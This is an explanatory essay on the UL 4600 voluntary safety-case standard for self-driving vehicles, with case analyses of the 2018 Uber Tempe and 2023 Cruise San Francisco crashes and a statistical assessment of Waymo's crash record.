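# UL 4600 and voluntary safety cases for self-driving cars: the arguments for and against

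## What UL 4600 asks of a company, and the objections to its cost

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for judging whether a company's safety case for its self-driving vehicle is complete and credible. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit that writes product safety standards, published the first edition on April 1, 2020. No federal rule requires companies to follow UL 4600, and much of the dispute over it is about what a safety case costs and whether anyone outside the company should check it.

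Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was the standard's primary author and is the best-known critic of the self-driving industry. When the standard came out, he was chief technology officer of Edge Case Research, an autonomous-vehicle safety firm. His statements about what the standard does and how little it burdens anyone therefore come from an interested party, as do the companies' complaints.

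### Claim, argument and evidence

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) traces safety cases to three British industrial disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Their logic comes from Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s described how people support conclusions they cannot prove outright. A claim rests on data, and a warrant explains why the data support the claim. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim would fail despite the data.

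In Hawkins's example, the top claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. Before arguing for it, the writer of the safety case has to specify which pump, what counts as routine, and what "adequately safe" means (here, that every risk is as low as reasonably practicable). The writer then splits the claim by hazard, into low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, and keeps dividing each branch until it ends in a test result or a document that someone can look up.

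The same method works for a car. Take the claim that a driverless taxi will not move off while a person is beneath it. "Beneath" might mean that any part of a body lies inside the vehicle's outline, and "move off" that any wheel turns. A first draft could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensors detect anyone beneath the car | Trials with dummies that technicians slid under a parked car, with the share of dummies the sensors missed |
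| The software holds the brakes for as long as it registers a person | Simulator runs, and tests in which engineers make a computer fail on purpose |
| Remote staff cannot order the car to move before checking the camera views | The written procedure and training records |

An assessor should notice that every dummy was placed under a parked car. The top claim covers a person beneath the car however that person got there, including after a collision, which may have broken a sensor or put the person where no camera points. The second line has a related gap because it relies on the unstated warrant that if the software registers nobody, nobody is there. The rebuttal is a person out of view of every sensor. The third line does not help, because the remote staff look through the same cameras.

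The company can respond by narrowing the claim to parked cars, in which case whoever signs the document can see that the hazard after a crash remains unresolved. Or it can change the car, for instance by making it stay put after any contact until somebody has looked underneath. Advocates of safety cases hope for the second response, since a safety case is most useful when it changes the design.

### What the standard requires

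Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes the 281-page first edition of UL 4600 as consisting mostly of things to consider, from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tire treads lying on fresh black asphalt. The standard does not supply a model safety case to copy. Each clause sets a requirement and lists "prompt elements" under it in four grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. A company can skip topics that do not apply to its vehicle.

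Under one clause of UL 4600, a company that claims its car perceives its surroundings well enough must report at least how often the system misses real objects and how often it detects objects that are not there, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used the voting draft. Both rates matter for the taxi above, since a car that mistakes every plastic bag for a person will block traffic. The clause lets the company choose how to produce the evidence.

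UL 4600 does not include a road test that vehicles must pass. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) stated at publication that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, and that it mandates no particular technology. Whoever writes the safety case must also define what "safe" means, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out. The standard covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not address the vigilance of a human driver, and on cybersecurity it requires little beyond a plan. The scope note in the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

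After the safety case is written, members of the development team assess its technical substance. An independent assessor from outside that team then audits it. In his *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021, Koopman explains that the assessor may be a company employee, although he told Mobility Engineering that he would rather see companies hire an outside firm. The assessor's report states how far the company has met the requirements and leaves out the contents of the safety case. The company need not publish the report or the safety case, and it earns no public certificate. Koopman said that only the people in the room know when the assessor signs off.

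Underwriters Laboratories issued a second edition on March 15, 2022. *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*, by UL Standards & Engagement, the organization's renamed standards arm, lists changes to the rules on safety cases, hazard logs, sensors and object tracking, and to the distinction between external and independent assessment. The third edition, published in March 2023, added examples for self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's store still listed the third edition as the most recent.

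### Why the gap exists

In most of the world's large car markets, a government body approves a vehicle type before sale. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then tests cars already on sale, investigates defects and presses for recalls. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and lamps, and how a car protects people in a crash. They barely cover driving, because that was done by human drivers, whom the states licensed.

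Driving software falls between the two arrangements. In 2019, the Department of Transportation offered guidance and left developers to submit voluntary assessments of their own safety, according to Axios' *Companies look to define safety guidelines for self-driving cars*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 page, still reports no mandatory federal regulations specific to these vehicles. Some states have rules, which differ widely. Federal regulation may change, since the Trump administration is working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). For now, a company can certify a robotaxi's brakes and headlamps under federal law, but no federal test covers the software that decides when to brake.

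### Too early, too rigid, too revealing

When Koopman and his colleagues were drafting UL 4600, plenty of people thought the industry was too young for a standard. In the same week of 2019 that Koopman publicly described the draft, eleven companies including BMW and Intel issued their own 157-page safety report, and Nvidia announced a rival effort on assessment methods. Axios noted that each group had an interest in seeing its own approach win. Koopman's answer to the objection is that UL 4600 standardizes how a company explains its car's safety, not how it designs the car. This seems right as far as it goes. A company about to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel ought to be able to explain why that is safe, and if it can't yet, it is too early to carry them. But because the standard is so flexible, outsiders can't use conformity with it to compare the safety of different cars.

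The worry that a standard freezes today's technology has a longer history. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* acknowledges that detailed standards set a solid minimum based on experience, but says they are slow to change and sometimes hinder new designs. UL 4600 mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't prescribe designs; a developer may use lidar or do without it. Koopman also promised revisions every year or two. The first three editions kept to that schedule, but no fourth had appeared as of mid-2026. Slow revision does less harm to a technology-neutral standard than to a prescriptive one, though UL 4600's lists of things to consider can only include lessons learned by 2023. Koopman acknowledges that faster revision would also burden companies, since each new edition can force them to rework their safety cases. The standard therefore lets them keep using the old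 edition for a transition period.

UL 4600 fully answers the objection about trade secrets, because it does not require companies to show technical information to the public or to any third party. Companies do still guard such material. In November 2026, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a podcast from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group with a seat on the original UL 4600 panel, criticized Tesla for seeking secrecy around its safety filings. Those filings go to a regulator, however, whereas a company can keep its UL 4600 safety case to itself. The standard therefore gives up public scrutiny, which is what many people outside the industry would want from it.

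### What it costs

The standard itself costs little. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is 291 pages long and sells in Germany for about 766 euros as a PDF. Anyone who registers can read the standard online for free, and Underwriters Laboratories charges no fee for conformity.

The large costs are staff time, assessors' fees and upkeep, and no developer appears to have published a figure for any of them. The nearest public figure comes from military aviation. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft took its manufacturers four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. That figure is a poor guide to the cost for a robotaxi, because the Nimrod was a 1960s design that changed slowly, whereas a driving system may get new software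 many times a year, and each release can weaken old evidence. In the taxi example, the dummy trials tested the earlier perception software, so somebody has to decide whether to repeat them when a new version is released.

Koopman answers complaints about the standard's length by saying that "you only have to do the stuff that matters". This somewhat understates the work, because a company must decide which prompts matter and defend each omission to an assessor. But companies pay for much of the underlying evidence anyway. Waymo (2020), for example, described hazard analysis, large-scale simulation and closed-course tests as part of its own method. UL 4600 adds the cost of combining such evidence into an argument, having someone check it and keeping it current. Companies know roughly how much this adds, but until one publishes the figure, claims that UL 4600 is too expensive or that it is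 cheap will remain unsupported.

No one can put a firm value on the benefit either. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins concede in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, and that nobody has shown they are at least as good a use of the money as other safety work. The three work at the University of York, where much of the theory of safety cases was developed, which gives their concession some weight. They add that the same is true of most safety activities, because accidents are rare and no company will build the same system twice for an experiment.

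### Paper safety

A more serious objection is that a safety case can make things worse. On September 2, 2006, the aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The manufacturers had written it without involving the crews and engineers who operated the aircraft. They left 40% of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the one that caused the fire, and officials approved the safety case during a PowerPoint session. Haddon-Cave called the result a culture of "paper safety".

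Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case method itself is flawed. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) is her best-known statement of this view. In her slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that confirmation bias leads people who set out to prove a system safe to look for evidence that it is, and that they will always find some. In testimony carried in MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she described firms where employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and little time making anything safe. She wants engineers to search from the start of design for ways the system can become dangerous, and to build in controls against them.

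Leveson's slides go too far in blaming the Nimrod accident primarily on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave lists the safety case as one of seven factors, which go back to design flaws in the 1960s, and he calls safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He wanted the armed forces to keep them, write them in-house, shorten them and rename them "risk cases". Leveson's argument about bias does not depend on Nimrod, though, and her opponents largely accept it. Habli and colleagues reject her complaint that companies write safety cases only after development ends, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk.

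Defenders respond by recommending better practice. Hawkins has the person writing the safety case stop after each layer of the argument, look for reasons it might be false, and deal with them before continuing. An independent review comes later. In one anecdote, from a system safety mailing list discussion titled *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer recalled setting out to show that an emergency door release made a passenger train safer, but finding that it raised the risk. He admitted that an author can ignore unwelcome evidence, so his story shows only that an honest author can accept it.

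UL 4600's long lists are a partial remedy, because they present hazards that an author would rather not think about. The standard's assessment rules are weaker. Haddon-Cave complained that audits of safety cases looked at process and neglected substance. Koopman's FAQ, written before the second edition revised the assessment rules, describes the independent assessor as mainly auditing whether the case is complete and traceable, while the development team judges the technical substance. Such an assessor would catch a missing section on people beneath the car, but might well miss that every test dummy was placed under a parked car.

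*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) collects published criticisms of safety cases, including that their value depends on the regulatory culture around them. In British nuclear power or rail, an operator needs a safety case to get approval. UL 4600 brought the method to the United States, where no federal official has to read a company's safety case or can withhold approval based on it.

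### Who has taken it up

Company statements about UL 4600 need careful reading because similar phrases can mean different things. "Conforms to" should mean that an independent assessor has signed off on the company's safety case. "Based on" means that the company took the structure of its safety case from the standard, and "informed by" may mean little more than that its engineers read the standard.

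Uber's former self-driving unit, whose test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, was an early supporter of UL 4600. Its head of safety, Nat Beuse, sat on the panel of 31 experts that approved the first edition. But the unit published its own safety case framework in July 2019, nine months before UL 4600 appeared, and Beuse spoke more about contributing to the standard than about following it. Aurora, which bought the unit in 2021, also had a representative on the panel, as did Argo AI, Intel and Nissan. Panel membership let a company influence the text but did not commit it to following the standard.

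Gatik, which runs autonomous delivery trucks for retailers such as Walmart and Kroger, goes further. In a 2026 article by UL Standards & Engagement, the company calls UL 4600 the "ideal foundation" for its safety case framework. Gatik is clearly saying that it based the framework on the standard, but it doesn't say that an assessor has found conformity. The article also promotes the standard to trucking firms while Congress considers a bill that would require them to have safety cases.

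Waymo's 2020 paper described UL 4600 as "a suggested standard" and discussed it alongside several other approaches. It found that many were worth considering but that none was fully sufficient on its own. Waymo decided when to remove the human driver by applying "careful safety and engineering judgment" to the results of its own methods. It later wrote its own safety case.

Uber now offers other companies' robotaxis through its app and is more cautious than its old unit was. In its guidelines for those partners, Uber (2025) encourages them to adopt a safety case but does not prescribe a single standard. Uber reviews whether a partner's submission is credible but does not verify the evidence behind it, and it asks the partner to certify that its vehicles are safe enough for public roads.

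Engineers still use UL 4600. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), a paper from the engineering society SAE International, treats it as a complement to a newer international document on automated driving. Companies can also buy outside assessment: UL Solutions (2023), the for-profit sister of the standards body, announced accreditation for certification schemes in autonomy safety. Public declarations of full conformity are much harder to find. Some companies may have met the standard without announcing it, as they are free to do, and outsiders cannot distinguish them from companies that never tried.

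## The Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023

On March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the street. Detailed public investigations of both crashes make it possible to ask what a safety case would have changed about each failure.

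### Tempe, March 2018

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. It reconstructed the Tempe crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Just before 10 p.m., as the car approached at about 45 mph, a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

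The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the neighboring lane. It also had no way to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing where there was no crosswalk.

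The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in such emergencies, because false alarms could otherwise make it brake violently for no reason. The operator got no alert when that second began. By the time it ended, the car could no longer stop in time without exceeding the braking limit Uber had set, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to soften a crash. The car sounded an alert and started to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph.

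This design left emergencies to the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause.

The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators weakly, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop watching it. It attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian, who crossed while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

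Uber's self-driving unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators per car from two to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors seldom looked at the footage. The few checks they made in the roughly ten months before the crash caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity. Volvo had an interest in that result, but Thatcham Research, a British research group, restaged the crash with a dummy and found that a standard car either missed the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

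Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, using motorized dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. The company therefore knew about the hazard, but it put software on the road that could not anticipate jaywalkers and relied on one operator's attention to avoid hitting them.

### The remedy the NTSB proposed

At the time, NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them or publish any evaluation of them. When the NTSB issued its report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require self-assessments from anyone testing on public roads and evaluate whether each company had adequate safeguards, including a way to check that operators were paying attention.

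An evaluator who put that question to Uber in 2017 would have learned that the company had cameras and rarely used them, so the NTSB's proposal fits the crash well. But the proposal depends on a legal mandate and a government reviewer. UL 4600 includes neither, so the Tempe crash is better evidence for outside review than for a voluntary standard.

A more basic difficulty with using the Tempe crash to argue for UL 4600 is that the standard did not exist in 2018. The NTSB mentioned the draft in its report, and noted that it was meant for production vehicles and would probably not give comprehensive guidance on testing. A test car with a human supervisor falls outside the standard's scope.

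Koopman and Beth Osyk dealt with test driving separately in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), and the NTSB cited their criticism of California's rule that companies report every year how often their software disengages or an operator takes over. A company can reduce its count by making the software slower to disengage, which may raise the risk, while a cautious company that disengages early looks worse. The count would have been little use in Tempe, where the danger was an operator who was not watching and so did not take over.

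*UL 4600 Plays Key Role in Uber's Safety Culture*, a short notice from the standard's publisher, ULSE, gives UL 4600 a large part in Uber's transformation after the crash. The dates suggest a smaller one. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, sixteen months before the first edition came out, it had already set up a safety department, put a second operator back in each car, installed real-time attention monitoring and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. UL 4600 may have helped Uber build on these changes, but it cannot have started them. The NTSB mainly credited the reviews that Uber had carried out or commissioned after the crash.

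### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise's cars had no one at the wheel. Contractors in Arizona could send guidance to a car that signaled for help, but they did not drive it or watch it continuously. After the crash, the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's response for the boards of Cruise and General Motors, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analyzed the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with California's Public Utilities Commission and attached a redacted copy of Exponent's.

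Koopman (2024) merged the two reports into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, so the figures come from Cruise's own consultants and only the interpretation is his.

| Seconds from impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal and starts to cross the car's lane | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane for the next one, where oncoming traffic soon blocks her way | 13.5 mph |
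| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan hits her in that lane | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The car issues steering and braking commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | 0 |
| +1.83 | The car sets off again to pull over | up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet | 0 |

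Koopman's first criticism is that the car accelerated for the whole 2.6 seconds the pedestrian was in its lane, because its software predicted she would be gone by the time the car arrived. He writes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024), a magazine version of the same analysis, that California law requires a vehicle to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. This slightly overstates the law, which, as quoted in his longer paper, requires drivers to reduce speed "or take any other action" necessary for the pedestrian's safety. The police cited the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian for violations. The criticism is still sound as engineering, because a slower car would have had more time to respond when she came back into its lane.

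Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software was also tracking them on paths that could meet. It could not account for a collision between two other road users, so the car drove on past them.

Cruise wrote in its public summary that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent had calculated that the car would have missed her completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. That calculation assumes that the software decides instantly, but the car took about half a second to order braking. Exponent thought that a human driver could not have reacted fast enough, so "unavoidably" is fair by that standard. It is harder to accept from an industry that, as Koopman points out, promotes its cars on their superior sensors and superhuman reactions.

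The dragging is much harder to excuse. The car misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, so its software made it pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognize that the car was already in the outermost lane. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout. The contractors in Arizona connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving, and it might have gone on for 100 feet if its wheels had not started to slip. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have remained stopped and investigated. The Nissan's driver, who had caused the first collision and fled, had no part in the dragging.

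### What Cruise disclosed

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging. The company had spent the night trying to correct early news stories that omitted the Nissan and blamed the robotaxi. Its staff showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging. They kept telling them that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, even hours after colleagues had established that it had moved again.

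On October 3, Cruise met the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), NHTSA and other officials. Its staff planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. On November 2, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, and that Cruise had offered $75,000 to settle cover-up allegations that could bring a $1.5 million fine. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

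Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. In support of that conclusion, internal messages show staff choosing the full video so that NHTSA could not accuse them of "hiding the ball", NHTSA received a copy within hours, and Cruise discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. However, the law firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators.

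A bad connection also does not easily explain the written reports. Cruise had to send NHTSA one report after one day and another after ten, and both left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel attributed the omission to a paralegal working with little oversight. Koopman found in the same documents that the deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved a draft narrative that left out the dragging. Senior people had therefore read the incomplete account and let it through, though this does not prove deceit.

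### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Cruise employees described the scenario as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The chief executive called it an extremely rare "edge case". When the engineering and safety teams asked on October 3 whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, he and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record. Earlier that year, Cruise had claimed that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. The company also said this was its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles.

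Even if those figures were sound as an average, they were a poor reason to keep driving, because the engineers had found a specific fault that other cars in the fleet could repeat in a similar collision. Cruise implicitly accepted this when it issued a recall a month later.

Koopman replies that a car hitting a pedestrian and throwing her into another lane is quite foreseeable. Engineers needed to ask what the car should do after a collision if it had lost track of a person nearby. They did not need to write down the exact chain of events in San Francisco in advance, which was surely improbable, and it seems unreasonable to expect that of them. They already had a reason to ask about lost pedestrians because Uber's car in Tempe had pushed the woman underneath itself and carried her along, as the NTSB reported in 2019. Cruise's engineers had also given the car different responses to side and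 frontal impacts, so they had already thought about what it should do after a crash.

### Koopman's lessons

Koopman concludes from the timeline that a car should slow down when a collision looks likely in the next lane, keep allowing for a person it can no longer track, and not move after a possible injury until a human has checked the scene. He suggests that Cruise may have programmed the quick pull-over because the city had complained so much about stalled robotaxis blocking traffic.

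Koopman's organizational advice is mostly about the night of the Cruise crash. Cruise's crisis team abandoned its response plan as "too manually intensive" and classed the crash as minor for two hours, although contractors at the scene could see blood and skin on the road. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that anyone at Cruise did. Koopman wants companies to rehearse their plans, pass bad news up quickly, tell regulators without being asked, and stop the fleet after a serious injury.

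He also argues that Cruise took safety drivers out of its cars too early, and that a driver would probably have prevented the dragging and might have prevented the first impact. The claim about the first impact deserves caution after Tempe. The NTSB reviewed research showing that people get worse at noticing failures as automation gets more reliable, and a bored driver in San Francisco might well have been looking elsewhere. The claim about the dragging is stronger, because even a distracted driver would notice running someone over. Koopman doesn't say what evidence would have justified removing the driver, a decision every robotaxi company eventually has to make.

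### What a safety case would have changed

Koopman never mentions UL 4600 in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, and the magazine version mentions it only in his author biography. He calls for "traditional safety engineering approaches such as hazard and risk analysis", which a company can use with or without UL 4600. Citing the Cruise crash as proof that the standard works goes further than Koopman, its primary author, did in these papers.

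Cruise does not appear to have published a full safety case or declared conformity with UL 4600. It issued a safety report in November 2022, which *How safe are Cruise robotaxis?* (Wessling, 2022) described as setting out the company's approaches and processes. Cruise also had a safety management system and a Passenger Safety Plan on file with the state. These could contribute to a safety case but do not amount to one. Quinn Emanuel left safety processes out of its review, so outsiders can't tell whether Cruise had missed the hazard or had found it and accepted the risk.

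In a safety case for Uber's test program, the important claim would have been that the operator would notice a hazard and brake in time. The warrant for that claim was that operators watch the road, which was false for at least the 18 people Uber had already caught with phones. Anyone honestly looking for rebuttals would have found those records, along with the missing alert and the second of suppressed braking. A sound safety case could therefore have caught most of what went wrong. It could not have made that operator put down her phone, though it could have led Uber to monitor her. But Uber had no safety manager, so it had nobody to write a sound case, and nobody in Arizona was going to ask for one.

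The San Francisco crash disproved the claim used as an example earlier, that a driverless taxi will not move off while a person is beneath it. A reviewer could have asked how the car distinguishes a side impact from a frontal one when the person is too close for its lidar to see properly. If Cruise had no good answer, it could have made the car wait for the staff in Arizona, which would have needed no new sensor. The same review might have exposed that the car had no response to a collision in the next lane. The half-second delay in braking is less clear-cut, because faster braking also means more false alarms, and a careful company might have defended the setting it chose.

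But the people identifying hazards for that safety case would have been colleagues of those who found the scenario insane. Under UL 4600, the independent assessor could also have been a colleague, and would have checked mainly for completeness. A good safety case would probably have caught the dragging hazard, but one that only conformed to the standard could have passed without addressing it.

No safety case would have prevented the disclosure failures. A company can write down how it will report a crash, but Cruise already had a written plan that applied that night, and its staff set it aside.

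Regulators did not catch the problem beforehand either. The NTSB had named California as one of two states with safety-driven rules on testing, yet CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) allowed Cruise to carry passengers at night without a safety driver, and Cruise (2022) reported that the DMV had approved a wider operational design domain that December. A compulsory safety document helps only if the official who reads it checks what the car does after hitting someone.

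## Waymo's crash record: can statistics show that a car is safe enough?

Cruise's executives kept their cars on the road after the San Francisco crash because the fleet's average looked good. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has a much longer record than Cruise and publishes much more of it. Its figures are the best available test of positive risk balance, the criterion that a self-driving vehicle should cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles.

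### The record through June 2026

On its Safety Impact page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

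| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

Waymo also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The smallest reduction, 48%, was in front-to-rear injury crashes, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

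Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars used, which leaves out freeways. It raises the human injury count because NHTSA estimates that drivers never report 32% of injury crashes to the police, but it does not adjust the counts for serious injuries or airbag deployments. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This weighting matters because the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

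The benchmark also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but two vehicles have crashed, which is one per 100 miles. Waymo's rate is calculated per vehicle, so the human rate must be too for the two to be comparable.

The most recent peer-reviewed paper behind this method, Kusano et al. (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that they found 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo's director of safety research co-wrote the paper, so an outside check was overdue.

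The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published its own analysis in July. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counts only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute still relied on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody can run the same test on Tesla or Zoox.

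The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Koopman calculates that a robotaxi that is empty half the time and carries one person the other half has, on average, a third as many people aboard as a human-driven taxi with the same passengers. But airbags go off in empty cars too, and airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes did. Empty seats also don't reduce injuries to pedestrians and cyclists.

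Kelsey Piper argues in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* that the evidence is already decisive. She says that city officials have to decide about Waymo, not robotaxis in general, that the effect is very large, that many flaws in the data make Waymo look less safe than it is, and that governments routinely act on much weaker evidence. (She discloses that her wife works at Google.) She was responding to Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), a Bloomberg article in which Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, said he had seen no unbiased analysis. The insurers' study, published six months later, largely answers that complaint, and Piper is right about injuries per mile on city streets.

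### Deaths are too rare

Suppose that human drivers cause deaths at random at a rate of *r* per mile. An equally dangerous fleet has a probability of e^(−*rm*) of driving *m* miles without a death. That probability drops to 5% when *rm* reaches 3.0, so a fleet with no deaths must drive 3.0/*r* miles to show with 95% confidence that it is safer than human drivers. The total rises to 4.74/*r* miles if the fleet has caused one death and 6.30/*r* if it has caused two.

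The RAND Corporation, a research institute, did this calculation in 2016 using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025. *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (NHTSA, 2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, though first-quarter rates tend to be low.

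| Deaths so far | Miles needed at 1.09 | At 1.10 | At 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 275 million | 272 million | 303 million |
| One | 435 million | 431 million | 479 million |
| Two | 578 million | 572 million | 636 million |

At the 2025 rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be just short of the distance it needs even if nobody had died. By January 2026, its cars had been in two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars, including a Waymo, waiting at a light and killed someone in another car. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then struck and killed the rider. With two deaths, Waymo has driven less than half the distance it needs.

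This comparison is also easy to get wrong in a way that counts against Waymo. Zipper quoted a researcher who divided Waymo's mileage at the time, 127 million, by two deaths and found the result worse than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. The Argument showed that this compares fatal crashes per vehicle with deaths per mile for everyone. Piper calculates that a human-driven vehicle is in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, which made Waymo's record slightly better. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles involved, and by his count Waymo's total share was 0.47 of a death.

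Based on Piper's figure, two fatal crashes mean that Waymo needs about 353 million miles, which it could reach around the end of 2026. A third fatal crash would raise the target to 434 million. In August, a car in Dallas knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A single crash that began with another driver can therefore raise the target by about 80 million miles, which is a good reason not to judge Waymo by deaths yet.

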